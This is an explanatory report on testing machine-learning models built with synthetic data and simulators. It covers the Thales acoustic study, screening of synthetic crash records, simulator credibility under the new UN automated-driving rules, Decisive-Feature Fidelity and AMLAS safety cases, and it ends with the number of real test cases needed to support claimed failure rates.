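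A pass rules out widespread copying but not a few copies. If the 5,000 records included exact copies of 20 patients' records, the expected count would rise by only about ten, well within the range of chance. The developer should therefore also look at the closest pairs individually. For images, the distance measure has to ignore trivial changes, such as mirroring a picture or moving it by a few pixels, which can make the pixel values very different.

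A pass doesn't show that the data are private either. Kulynych and colleagues criticise the widespread assumption that plausible fake records protect the people in the source data, since an attacker who can reconstruct records doesn't need to find a copy. A developer can test privacy more directly by training the generator repeatedly, with and without chosen records, and checking whether an attacker can tell from the output if those records were used. This test is much stronger than measuring distances, but it takes much more computation and covers only the attacks that somebody tried. The generator has to use differential privacy to provide a guarantee.

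Copying can also inflate the results of the usefulness test. If the developer trains the generator on all the real data before setting some aside for testing, the synthetic training set may contain near-copies of the test images. The model would then score well by memorising them. Thales therefore recommends removing the real test set before generating any data. Images from the same patient, or from the same few seconds of driving, should stay on the same side of the split because they are nearly identical.

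### Train on synthetic, test on real

To find out whether synthetic data can replace real data, the developer trains one model on each and tests both on the same held-out real data. This check is called "train on synthetic, test on real". The developer compares the two scores because 80% from the model trained on synthetic data is encouraging if the other model scores 82%, but alarming if it scores 97%.

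Passing the test shows that the synthetic data contain what this type of model needs for this task, on cases like those in the test set. The result may not hold for another model. For example, Zhu and colleagues' village scenes improved five detectors and made seven worse. Two models with the same average score can also fail on different inputs, so the developer should compare their errors case by case to see whether the model trained on synthetic data misses more of the dangerous cases. The test also won't reveal a backdoor, since data from a poisoned generator can raise accuracy on clean images.

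Most developers have some real data and want to know whether adding synthetic data helps. In Kulynych and colleagues' notation, the question is whether

$$L_Q(\theta_{\text{aug}}) < L_Q(\theta_{\text{base}})$$

Here $L_Q$ is the error on the distribution $Q$ of inputs that the model will receive in service, $\theta_{\text{base}}$ is the model trained on real data alone, and $\theta_{\text{aug}}$ is the model trained on both real and synthetic data. In a fair comparison, both models train on the same real examples for the same number of passes. The comparison should also include a simpler alternative, such as repeating or rotating the rare examples, because synthetic data are worth producing only if they work better than that alternative.

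Repeating the comparison with different amounts of real data can help show how many real images the synthetic set replaces. For example, if 400 real images plus the synthetic set give the same recall as 1,000 real images alone, the synthetic set is worth about 600 real images for that purpose. A manager can compare that figure with the cost of collecting 600 more real images.

### Thales and Faculty's acoustic experiment

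The study of acoustic targets used a version of this test. In *Synthetic data is not a shortcut*, Collins, Clay and colleagues (2026) describe the study as joint work by Thales and the AI company Faculty, and argue that nobody can claim assurance for a model trained on synthetic data without first having a way to assure the data. Both companies sell AI to defence customers and would benefit if buyers came to expect this kind of testing, although their results do not reflect well on the synthetic images.

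The engineers trained a small image classifier on six mixtures of real and synthetic data, then tested each model separately on real and on synthetic images. They used two scores. The $F_2$ score depends on the threshold above which an image counts as a target, and gives recall more weight than precision:

$$F_2 = \frac{5\,TP}{5\,TP+FP+4\,FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of targets found, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of targets missed. The other score, PR AUC, is the area under the curve of precision against recall. It measures how well the model ranks targets above clutter across all thresholds. Only 11 of the 28 real targets were available for training, so in some mixtures the engineers multiplied them to 1,251 by augmentation.

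| Training data | $F_2$, real test | $F_2$, synthetic test | PR AUC, real test | PR AUC, synthetic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Synthetic, 11 real targets, 1,251 real clutter images | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| Synthetic, 11 real targets, 12 real clutter images | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Synthetic, real clutter, multiplied real targets | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
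| The same with half the synthetic images | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Real only, with multiplied targets | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The top row shows that synthetic tests can mislead. The model trained only on synthetic images scored 0.98 on synthetic images but 0.17 on real ones.

Thales measures the quality of synthetic data by the difference between a model's scores on real and synthetic data, which it wants to be close to zero. The model trained on real data did well by this measure, with a difference of 0.09 in $F_2$ and 0.03 in PR AUC. Two of the models trained on mixtures had larger differences but scored higher on real images, at 0.85 and 0.83 against 0.74. A small difference therefore does not guarantee usefulness, since even a model that guessed at random would show no difference.

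The evidence is too weak to conclude that those two mixtures made the detector better, because no model clearly beat a program that calls every real test image a target. The counts in the paper imply that 17 real targets remained for validation and testing combined, apparently with 17 real clutter images. In a test with equal numbers of each, such a program would find all $n$ targets and raise $n$ false alarms, for an $F_2$ of $5n/(5n+n)\approx 0.83$, which equals the score of one of the two mixtures. With nine targets and nine clutter images, a detector that flagged everything except one clutter image would score 0.85.

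The PR AUC scores are consistent with this. Random ranking would score about 0.5 on such a test, and the model trained on real data scored 0.52 and 0.55. It treated real and synthetic images alike because it could barely recognise a target in either. Thales did not expect these small models to do well on real data, and calls the experiment a proof of concept.

A test set with equal numbers of target and clutter images also represents operational use poorly. The original collection had about 45 clutter images for every target. At that ratio, the program that flags everything would score about 0.10, and the ranking of the six models might change completely.

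For each model, the engineers set one threshold using real validation images and another using synthetic ones, then applied each to the matching test set. Tuning the thresholds separately can hide part of the domain gap, since a model that gives all real images lower scores gets a lower threshold for them. The synthetic-only model had no real validation images, and the paper does not explain how its threshold for real data was set. If it used the synthetic threshold, that could largely explain why it scored only 0.17, the worst result in the table. The same model had the highest PR AUC on real images, 0.72, so it ranked real targets above real clutter better than any of the others. With a few real images for setting the threshold, it might have been one of the best detectors in the table.

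With so few test images, any of these explanations could be wrong. The paper gives no confidence intervals. If the test contained nine real targets, each miss would lower recall by 11 points, and a detector that found eight of the nine could have a true recall anywhere from 52% to nearly 100%. The paper also does not say whether the engineers made the 1,251 multiplied targets only from the 11 training images. If some came from test images, the results for those mixtures would be too high.

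The engineers learned more by plotting, in two dimensions, the features that one of the mixed models uses to make its decision. The training images formed four groups, which separated real from synthetic as clearly as target from clutter, although the model was trained only to tell target from clutter. Among unseen images, the model separated synthetic targets from synthetic clutter but not real targets from real clutter. Collins and colleagues describe this as a warning of shortcut learning. Such a plot needs only a handful of real images and can reveal a problem that an average score would hide, but it can't show how often the detector will fail.

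### Screening the samples

All these tests evaluate a dataset as a whole. If only some of the examples are good, a developer may prefer to keep those and discard the rest. Li, Ren and colleagues tried this in *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026), using reports of US crashes involving automated vehicles. They wanted to use facts such as the speed limit, the movements of the vehicles and the type of road user involved to predict how badly people were hurt. Of 1,477 crashes, 1,336 caused no injury, 109 caused minor injuries and only 32 caused anything worse.

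They generated more synthetic records of injury crashes than they needed, then had a committee of models assess each one. The committee consisted of three types of classifier trained only on real crashes, and excluded the type that would make the final predictions. The researchers computed four scores for each record:

- Confidence is the average probability that the committee gives to the record's intended label.
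- Margin is the gap between that probability and the probability of the next most likely label.
- Consistency is the share of the committee that would choose the intended label.
- Density is a measure of how close the record is to its nearest neighbours in the reference data.

The records were ranked by dominance to avoid choosing weights for the four scores. One record dominates another with the same label if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Records that no other record dominates go into the training set first.

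The best version used confidence, margin and density. It raised recall for minor injuries from 0.12 to 0.18, or from about four to about six correct out of 33 in each test, on average. Balanced accuracy, the average recall over the three classes, rose from 0.358 to 0.377, while guessing would give 0.333. The model recognised none of the more serious injuries.

The improvement is small and may not be real, though Li and colleagues present it as evidence that screening improves reliability. The standard deviations over five random splits overlap. The researchers also compared 16 versions on the test data and highlighted the best, which biases the result in that version's favour. None of the versions was trained without synthetic records, so the comparison can't show whether the screened records were better than none. Overall accuracy was 87%, lower than the roughly 90% that always predicting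 "no injury" would achieve.

They also report that the accepted records had more support from real crashes. Of the real crashes nearest to accepted minor-injury records, 17% were also minor-injury crashes, up from 12% without screening. But density was one of the acceptance criteria, so some gain was to be expected, and 83% of the neighbours still had a different label.

The committee's main weakness is that its models were trained on the same scarce data, each with only about 18 of the more serious crashes. With so few examples, a model can hardly distinguish a realistic serious crash from an unrealistic one, and it will tend to favor records that resemble its training examples. This screening can remove obvious mistakes, but it may also remove the variety that the developer wanted the generator to add.

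Paxton and colleagues screened whole classes of image instead of single samples, looking for a simple measurement that would predict which classes of the poorer synthetic dataset would train badly. The best predictor was the entropy of the brightness values, which is high when an image uses many levels of brightness about equally often, while average brightness was of little use. The more a class differed from the real images in entropy, the more its $F_1$ score tended to fall, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.87 depending on the classifier and the colour scale.

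This check takes little computation and needs no training, so it could be a sensible first look at images of unknown quality. However, the researchers calculated 135 correlations, each from only ten classes, so the largest is probably an overestimate. Brightness would also be the wrong thing to measure if the generator got shapes wrong. Paxton and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to medical images.

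### Needing the data that are missing

To find out whether synthetic data help, a developer needs test data that represent the conditions of use, but developers often generate synthetic data precisely because they lack such data. Kulynych and colleagues call this a circular dependency. Testing on more synthetic data doesn't resolve it, since Odunlami and colleagues showed that a model can pass any such test and still fail on cases the generator never produces.

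In their example, a hospital adds synthetic patients to a small dataset, and its diagnostic model improves in internal tests. If another hospital then uses the model on a different population, the improvement may disappear or reverse, and neither hospital could have known this from the internal tests. The problem is worse in a clinical trial that adds synthetic patients to its control group. The true effect of the treatment is unknown, so researchers cannot check whether the synthetic patients moved the estimate closer to it.

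Synthetic data can still be useful when testing it requires real data, because testing usually takes less data than training. Kulynych and colleagues suggest that a developer might have hundreds of real examples, too few to train on but enough to test with. They consider a small representative test set essential before anyone deploys a model trained on synthetic data. A team with very little real data may therefore have to use all of it for testing and train on synthetic data alone, a hard decision when every real image would also improve the model.

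Another option is to stretch a few reliable labels over many unlabelled recordings. Prediction-powered inference does this by having a model label everything and then correcting for the model's mistakes. If $g(x)$ is the model's label for a recording and $y$ is the label from a human expert, the estimate of an average is

$$\hat\theta = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} g(\tilde x_i) + \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(y_j-g(x_j)\big)$$

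where the first sum covers $N$ unlabelled recordings and the second covers the $n$ that the expert has checked. Suppose that an automatic checker reports that a detector went wrong on 4% of 10,000 real images. On a random 400 of the same kind, the checker reports errors on 18 and a person finds 24, so the correction is 1.5 points and the estimate is 5.5%. If the two disagreed on 14 of the 400 images, the margin of error is about 1.9 points. Using the 400 human labels alone would give 6% with a margin of 2.3 points. The gain is equivalent to having a person check about 620 images instead of 400.

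The method needs real recordings from the conditions of use, so it helps only developers who have such recordings but lack labels for them. Kulynych and colleagues note that research on comparable guarantees for entirely synthetic records has only just begun.

Thales proposes to test the generator on clutter, where real images are plentiful enough to check thoroughly whether the synthetic ones are realistic. Once the generator can produce clutter that is indistinguishable from real clutter, the change needed to produce targets should be much smaller. Success with clutter would be good evidence that the generator handles noise, sediment and the quirks of the sensor, but much weaker evidence that it produces realistic targets, because a target's shape and material may reflect sound differently from anything else on the seabed.

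A team with 28 real targets could also divide them into seven groups of four and train seven models, leaving a different group out each time and testing the model on that group. The team would have to retrain the generator each time as well, because it learns its style from real images. This would give 28 test results instead of about nine. Even if the models found all 28 targets, a true miss rate of 10% would still be plausible. The 28 images might also all come from similar stretches of seabed.

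## How do you test whether a simulator can stand in for the real world?

Developers test a simulator for a stated purpose and under stated conditions by comparing its predictions with measurements from a track or road. The comparison matters most when one simulator supplies both the training and test scenes. A driving system can then learn the simulator's mistakes and pass the test because of them.

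Suppose a simulator gives wet roads the grip of dry ones. The car from the earlier stopping-distance example, travelling at 14 metres per second and braking at 7 m/s², then stops in 21 metres on a simulated wet road, so the driving model learns that it can wait to brake until an obstacle is about that close. Simulated wet-road tests don't reveal the error because they use the same grip. On a real wet road where the tyres allow braking at only 4 m/s², the car needs 31.5 metres to stop and hits the obstacle at about 33 km/h.

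If a simulator models tyre grip incorrectly, running more tests in it won't reveal the error, because every run uses the same incorrect grip. A million runs without a collision would be strong evidence only about driving in the simulator. Searching the simulator for failures wouldn't expose the error either, and a second simulator would repeat it if its builders had used the same tyre data.

### From a claim to its limits

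A credibility assessment demonstrates and documents that a simulation is accurate enough for the claim it supports. It starts with the intended use, which determines how accurate the simulator must be. A rough simulator may be accurate enough for choosing which scenes to try on a track, but much too rough to replace the track test. Engineers test specific claims, such as whether the simulator predicts stopping distances to within 2 metres on dry and wet asphalt from 30 to 60 km/h, because the claim that a simulator is "realistic" is too vague to test.

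Verification checks that the software solves its own equations correctly. For the simulated car, the exact braking distance is 14 metres. A program that updates the car's position every 0.1 seconds, using the speed at the start of each step, gives 14.7 metres. Halving the step to 0.05 seconds gives 14.35 metres, which halves the error, as theory predicts for this method. The engineers can therefore be fairly confident that the code is right and can choose a step small enough for their purpose. They also check that repeated runs of the same scene with the same settings give the same result.

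A program can pass verification and still use the wrong value for grip, so the engineers also need validation, which compares its predictions with reality. Suppose they make ten emergency stops on a wet track, and the real car takes an average of 1.2 metres longer to stop than the simulated one, with a standard deviation of 0.8 metres. The average error is then between about 0.6 and 1.8 metres, with 95% confidence, which is inside the 2-metre limit. But the next single stop could be from 0.7 metres shorter to 3.1 metres longer than predicted. The simulator therefore passes if the claim was about the average stop, but not if it was about each stop, which is a good reason to settle the wording before the test.

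Engineers also need to validate a simulator against data they didn't use to tune it. If they adjusted the tyre model until it matched ten real braking tests, the match is little evidence that the model is accurate, and they need further tests to check it. The same applies to the simulated sensors and people. If simulated pedestrians always jump back, for example, a car may look safer in the simulator than it would be on the road.

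Sensitivity analysis finds out which inputs matter most. The stopping distance is

$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $\tau$ the reaction time and $a$ the braking deceleration. At the values above, an extra 0.1 seconds of reaction time adds 1.4 metres, a loss of 0.5 m/s² in braking adds about 1 metre, and an error of 0.2 m/s in the speed adds 0.5 metres. Uncertainty analysis combines these. If they are typical errors (one standard deviation) and independent of each other, the combined figure is

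$$\sqrt{1.4^2 + 1.0^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 1.8 \text{ metres}$$

so the honest prediction is 21 metres, give or take about 3.5. A simulated car that stops 1 metre short of a pedestrian has therefore not clearly passed. A real simulator has thousands of inputs, and engineers estimate the combined effect by running it many times with values drawn from plausible ranges.

The assessment ends with limits of validity, the ranges within which the evidence supports the claim. Tests on dry and wet asphalt don't show whether the simulator is accurate on ice. Combinations of conditions are harder to handle, because a simulator that is accurate in fog and accurate at night may be inaccurate in fog at night, when headlights scatter off the droplets. Developers want simulation most for crashes and near-misses that nobody can stage safely, and validation data are scarcest for these cases. The claim then rests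 on extrapolation from milder cases, and engineers can support it only indirectly, for instance by validating the simulated tyres, camera and pedestrian movements separately.

### What the UN rules ask of a simulator

In June 2026, the UN forum that sets vehicle standards voted for two sets of rules on automated driving systems, which have the same technical aims but fall under different international agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 governs approvals that participating countries recognise from one another, while a Global Technical Regulation gives countries a text to write into their own law. The forum established the Global Technical Regulation on 24 June, according to its minutes in *ADS* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects documents on vehicle rules.

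Regulation No. 185 was still a draft on 30 July, according to a legal notice the United Nations (2026) issued that day. It counts as adopted, and takes effect, unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, so it will likely take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported instead that the rules would enter into force in roughly a month.

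According to UN News, manufacturers must ensure that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria. *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, by Elliot London, an engineer at the simulator company rFpro, gives the most detailed account of these criteria, describing the draft Global Technical Regulation before the vote. By London's account, a manufacturer must state each simulation toolchain's purpose, limitations, assumptions and sources of uncertainty. It must also document estimates of numerical error, review validation results and explain any discrepancy between simulated and real results. A late amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs added a paragraph explicitly requiring manufacturers to document each toolchain's scope and limitations. These duties closely match the steps of a credibility assessment.

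The rules do not set a minimum level of fidelity. London writes that quality has to be proportionate to risk, and thinks the regulators avoided a threshold because accuracy depends so much on how someone configures a simulator. This makes sense, since no single number would suit both tyres and cameras, but it means two assessors could disagree about whether the same 1.2-metre error is acceptable. London's account of rFpro's own checks shows how much the evidence can vary. The company validated its camera model against both theoretical and experimental data. It validated its lighting, fog and overcast clouds against theoretical data, which is useful but weaker evidence than agreement with photographs taken in fog.

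*UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by the testing-software vendor Foretellix, quotes a paragraph of Regulation No. 185 that has assessors check whether virtual, track and road tests together cover enough to support the safety case. A manufacturer can therefore use simulation to fill a gap in its road tests. The assessor then has to check whether anyone validated the simulator in that part of the operational design domain, because simulation may be the only source of evidence there.

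Under No. 185, a national approval authority or a technical service, a testing body that the authority designates, does the checking. Under the Global Technical Regulation, who does it depends on the country. In both cases the assessor mostly judges the manufacturer's evidence. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, the Japanese representative told the forum in March that the drafts depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass marks.

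That guidance sets explanations and examples beside the text of the rules, including those on simulation credibility. It does not introduce new obligations, as GlobalAutoRegs notes, and the working group still has it on the agenda for December 2026. Two proposals for its wording would affect simulation directly:

- SAE, an engineering association, proposed in April 2026 that the authority may ask for test evidence on scenarios the manufacturer left out, and for variations on those it included. GlobalAutoRegs adds that the variations should be compatible with what the toolchain can do.
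- Another proposal would let assessors run their confirmatory tests virtually, within the toolchain's scope, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

Asking for new scenarios guards well against a manufacturer that tests only what it knows will pass, but it does little against errors in the simulator if the scenarios run on the manufacturer's own simulator. In the wet-road example, the authority could invent a hundred new scenes and the car would pass them all. An assessor who wants independent evidence therefore needs some confirmatory tests on a track.

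The draft's credibility requirements cover the tools and conditions the manufacturer used to test whether the vehicle operates safely, according to a US notice in the Federal Register. On this description, they don't cover a simulator that only generates training images. An auditor could still ask about training data, because the safety management system has to cover the whole life cycle. A Dutch proposal dated 22 October 2026 would address training data more directly by requiring an AI management system that covers the data life cycle, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

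The gap matters a great deal if the same simulator is used for training and testing. A manufacturer could document the simulator's limitations as a test tool without considering that the driving model had learned to exploit them. The gap matters less than it seems if the tests are independent of the training simulator, because they should then reveal failures learned from bad training data.

Even for testing, regulators have not settled how to grade a simulator's credibility. France reported on a May 2026 workshop about introducing virtual tests more widely in vehicle rules. It listed uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels among the matters that still need agreement, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing*.

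### Four ways to compare a real and a synthetic scene

For a braking car, the engineers can compare two distances. For a camera they have to compare two images, and what counts as a small difference depends on the model that processes them. The usual approach is a paired test. The tester takes a real image $x_r$ and a synthetic image $x_s$ of the same scene from the same camera position, and runs both through the same system under test $F$. The comparison can then take place at several layers:

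| Layer | What the tester compares | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Input appearance | The two images | Faint differences that change the model's output |
| Model output | $F(x_r)$ and $F(x_s)$ | Whether a difference in output could hurt anyone |
| Safety-relevant output | Only the differences that could cause harm | A right answer for the wrong reason |
| Evidence used | The image regions on which each output depends | Errors in the method that finds those regions |

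For example, a pedestrian detector might place a box 20 pixels too far left in the synthetic image. This is the same error at the output layer wherever the pedestrian is, but at the safety layer it is trivial if she is far from the road and serious if the shift puts the box outside the car's path.

The evidence layer concerns whether the model relies on the same features in both images. A steering model may give the same angle for a real image and its synthetic counterpart, but rely on lane markings in the first and an odd patch of sky in the second. The model then passes the simulated test for a reason that doesn't exist on the road, and the result may not carry over to a scene with a different sky.

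### Decisive-Feature Fidelity

Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, measure this with a score called Decisive-Feature Fidelity, or DFF. The group, based mainly at the University of Warwick, defines the decisive parts of an image as those that have to change to shift the model's output by a set amount. Software starts from the image $x$ and adjusts its pixels to find an altered image $x'$ that makes this sum small:

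$$\big(s(x')-s_{\text{target}}\big)^2 + w\,\mathrm{mean}|x'-x| + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(x')$$

Here $s$ is a single number that summarises the model's output, such as the steering value, and $s_{\text{target}}$ is 0.1 away from its value on the original image. The middle term keeps the change small, and the last penalises speckle. From all the altered images that achieve at least 80% of the intended shift, the software picks the one that differs least from the original. The decisive map $M(x)$ records how much each pixel changed. The software averages each map over a grid of 16 by 16 cells and compares the two grids:

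$$\mathrm{DFF}(x_r,x_s;F) = \frac{1}{256}\sum_{p=1}^{256}\big(\widetilde M(x_r)_p-\widetilde M(x_s)_p\big)^2$$

A lower fidelity score is better, and zero means the two grids are identical. The scores are comparable only within one model. A second version averages the map over each type of object, such as road, pole or sky, so an engineer can see which types gained or lost influence.

The researchers used KITTI, a collection of real driving images, and Virtual KITTI 2, which recreates the same drives frame by frame in a renderer. They retrained ten diffusion generators to produce images in the style of Virtual KITTI 2 from colour-coded maps of its scenes. They then compared the output with the real KITTI images, using 96 pairs from three scenes. The three fixed models predicted a steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines.

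If similar outputs implied similar evidence, output agreement and DFF would have a strongly negative rank correlation, because high agreement would go with a low distance. The researchers found nothing like that, in the main scenes or in 60 pairs from two scenes they had kept out of the generators' training:

| Fixed model | Output agreement and DFF, main scenes | Output agreement and DFF, held-out scenes | Appearance and DFF, held-out scenes |
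|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | +0.22 | −0.07 | +0.05 |
| Drivable area | −0.14 | −0.05 | −0.41 |
| Lane lines | −0.09 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

The correlation for steering in the main scenes has the wrong sign. Safaei and colleagues describe the relationships as weak and inconsistent at most. That is fair for output agreement, but the −0.41 correlation for appearance and drivable area is stronger, so appearance was informative for at least one model. The appearance score compares each generated image with its Virtual KITTI 2 target, not with the real photograph, so a generator could score well by copying an unrealistic renderer.

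The generators were not good stand-ins for reality. The average score for steering agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This corresponds to a difference of about 0.23 in the steering value, more than twice the shift the researchers used to define decisive evidence. For the drivable area, the real and synthetic results overlapped by 45% on average. Three of the ten generators failed visibly, but leaving them out did not make output agreement a better guide. The study therefore shows that output agreement was a poor guide to the evidence used among mediocre simulators. It might be a better guide with a very accurate one.

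### A planted shortcut, and a null result

A lack of correlation could also mean that DFF measures only noise. To rule this out, Safaei and colleagues trained two copies of the steering model on images with a small patch in the top left corner. One copy learned to steer by the brightness of the patch. For the other copy, the brightness was uninformative, so it had to keep using the road. On 60 new frames, they set the patch to match the original model's own prediction. Both copies then scored 0.66 for agreement with the original, so they could not be distinguished by their outputs.

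DFF could distinguish a copy of the steering model that used the patch from one that used the road. The decisive map put 3.5 times as much of its weight on the patch as chance would give for the copy that used the patch, and 0.7 times as much for the copy that used the road. The copy that used the patch was also 2.1 times as far from the original model as the other copy. This is convincing evidence that the method can detect a gross shortcut in the steering model. However, the test compares two models on one image, whereas a simulator check compares one model on two images. The researchers could not build a similar test for the other two models. An earlier attempt to plant shortcuts in the synthetic images, which used a different method to find the regions, had no significant effect on the score.

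It would also be useful to train a generator to reduce DFF, so that the model used the same evidence in its images as in real ones. Nine of the ten generators had extra guidance during training, and six of those nine used DFF or its object-based version. None of the nine was significantly better on these measures than the generator without guidance, though with 96 pairs the study could have missed a modest benefit. The same group had reported an improvement in an earlier paper, which used a lighter method of adjustment and a different split of the data. The group doesn't yet know which of those changes made the benefit disappear.

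### Doubts about the explanation

DFF depends on software that explains a model's output, and such explanations are known to be unstable. Safaei and colleagues tested theirs thoroughly. When they restarted the search from slightly different points, the maps stayed similar, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.93. When they replaced the steering model's learned weights with random ones, the map still had a correlation of 0.56 with the original. This result is more worrying, because it means a good part of the map reflects the image rather than what the model learned.

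They also recomputed the distances with a simpler method, which uses the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. For the drivable-area model, the two methods ranked the pairs in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.87. For the steering and lane-line models, the correlations were only 0.13 and 0.11, so which pairs looked worst depended heavily on the method. Output agreement remained a poor guide under both methods.

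The researchers therefore recommend using DFF as a screen. A high score can justify a closer look at a simulated scene, but a low score does not show that the scene is safe to rely on. The check needs little computing time: all 96 pairs for ten generators and three models took about 50 minutes on one graphics processor. The need for matched pairs is more restrictive, because somebody has to drive the real route and rebuild it in the simulator, which is impossible for dangerous scenes that nobody has recorded.

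### Do simulated failures happen on the track?

A paired test of single images also leaves out how a slight steering error moves the car and changes the next image. In earlier work that Safaei and colleagues cite, Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) found that tests on fixed images can disagree with tests in which the model drives. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Mind the gap!*, compared virtual with physical testing and found that results transfer only to a limited extent.

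Engineers can measure how well a particular simulator's results transfer to the real world by staging scenes on a track, including some that the car failed in simulation and some that it passed. Suppose they stage 40 of each, and the car fails 26 of the scenes it had failed in simulation and 3 of those it had passed. The simulator looks useful, since the car is nearly nine times as likely to fail a scene on the track if it failed that scene in simulation.

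If the car failed 50 of 1,000 simulated scenes, applying those rates to the full set gives about $50 \times 0.65 \approx 33$ real failures among the scenes it failed and $950 \times 0.075 \approx 71$ among the scenes it passed. More than two-thirds of the real failures would therefore be in scenes the car had passed in simulation. The estimate is rough because the 7.5% rate comes from 3 failures in 40 scenes, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 20%. Even the low end would leave about 15 failures undetected.

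Developers have reason to stage simulated failures on a track because they want to understand and fix them. They have less reason to stage scenes the car passed in simulation, even when the safety case relies on those passes. Engineers should choose passed scenes at random from the whole set, including some near the limits of validity, and stage each more than once because small differences in timing can turn a near-miss into a collision. If a scene is too dangerous to stage with people, they can use soft dummies and lower speeds, as long as they rerun the simulation with the same dummies and speeds before comparing the results.

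## How much real evidence does a safety case still need?

A safety case still needs enough real test cases to support the claimed failure rate, however many synthetic ones the developer has. Showing that a detector misses fewer than 1% of people takes about 300 independent real cases without a miss, and showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Synthetic data can reduce the real data needed for training and help engineers find failures, but they barely reduce the number of real test cases needed.

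### How the argument is built

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a University of York method for building a safety case for a machine-learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each of which produces part of the argument. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the stages with a car that has to recognise stop signs.

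In the first stage, the engineers derive requirements from hazards. Missing a stop sign could send the car into a junction at speed, so the detector must find any stop sign on the planned path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. A false detection could cause a rear-end collision, so the probability of one must be below 1% in each frame. In the second stage, the engineers turn these requirements into a measurable target for the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness and damage to the sign. They also have to justify that figure, because the score combines misses with false alarms, and a model can score well while still producing too many of one or the other.

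The third stage covers the data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the example, the images come from Germany, so somebody has to remove any that show signs not used on British roads. Trained staff draw each box around the whole sign, even where something hides part of it. There are too few images of heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic ones.

Adding synthetic rain makes the dataset more complete but raises the question of whether the added data are relevant. Hawkins and colleagues want developers to identify the gaps between a simulation and reality and show that those gaps don't matter for safety. The safety case must therefore also claim that training on synthetic heavy rain improves detection in real heavy rain, and the evidence for that claim has to include some data from real heavy rain.

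A generator also makes it easy to overstate how complete a dataset is. Hawkins and colleagues describe a classifier that faces 16,856 combinations of 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction. A simulator could generate data for every combination, but showing a failure rate below 1% in each would take about five million real cases, so the developer has to decide which combinations matter most for safety and test those.

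In the fourth stage, the developers train the model, record their choices and test it on data of their own. In the fifth, they hand it over for independent tests on verification data that they have never seen. In the sixth, engineers install the model, test it again on the real hardware and monitor it in use. Synthetic and adversarial data can weaken any of these stages:

| Part of the argument | What can go wrong | Extra evidence |
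|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | A robustness target in pixel changes has no link to a hazard | An explanation of how each threat model could lead to harm |
| Relevant data | Synthetic images differ from the sensor's in ways that affect the model | Results on real images from the same sensor |
| Complete data | Synthetic cases hide a lack of real ones | Separate counts of real and synthetic cases for each condition |
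| Accurate data | The simulator and the human labellers follow different rules | One labelling rule, checked on both kinds of data |
| Balanced data | Added failure cases distort the model's probabilities | Calibration on data with natural frequencies |
| Model learning | Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs | A comparison with the same model trained without it |
| Verification | Synthetic tests share the generator's mistakes | Real cases that the generator never used |
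| Deployment | A monitor tuned on synthetic images misjudges real ones | Thresholds set on real images |

Poisoning is harder to fit into this structure because an image from a clean-label attack can meet all four data requirements. It can be relevant and correctly labelled, and it does no harm to completeness or balance. The safety case therefore needs a separate claim about provenance. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* (2026) lists traceability, the ability to link data back to their source, among the properties whose loss can create a hazard. AMLAS already requires a log of how the developers collected and generated the data, so that is a natural place for the provenance record.

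*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents the most complete public example of an AMLAS safety case, for an emergency-braking system called SMIRK that detects pedestrians. SMIRK learned from simulated images and runs in a simulator, so the safety case supports claims about simulated pedestrians only. The safety case was large even for a very limited operational design domain, and AMLAS calls for 34 pieces of evidence. Borg and colleagues found that synthetic data particularly limited the value of the negative examples, which are scenes without a pedestrian. This is plausible because a real street contains far more things that a detector could mistake for a person than anyone would model. Borg and colleagues also left out deliberate attacks, following the scope of the safety standard they used.

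AMLAS was written mainly for supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to systems that learn by trial and reward.

### Counting real cases

If a detector fails on a share $p$ of cases, the probability that it gets $n$ independent cases right is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

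$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Ten successes out of ten show only that the failure rate is below about 26%. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, report that most robotics studies use few real trials, such as 20 to 40. Even with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 14% after 20 trials and 7% after 40.

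Each failure raises the number of cases needed:

| Upper bound to show | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 cases | 46 | 61 |
| 1% | 299 cases | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 cases | 4,742 | 6,294 |

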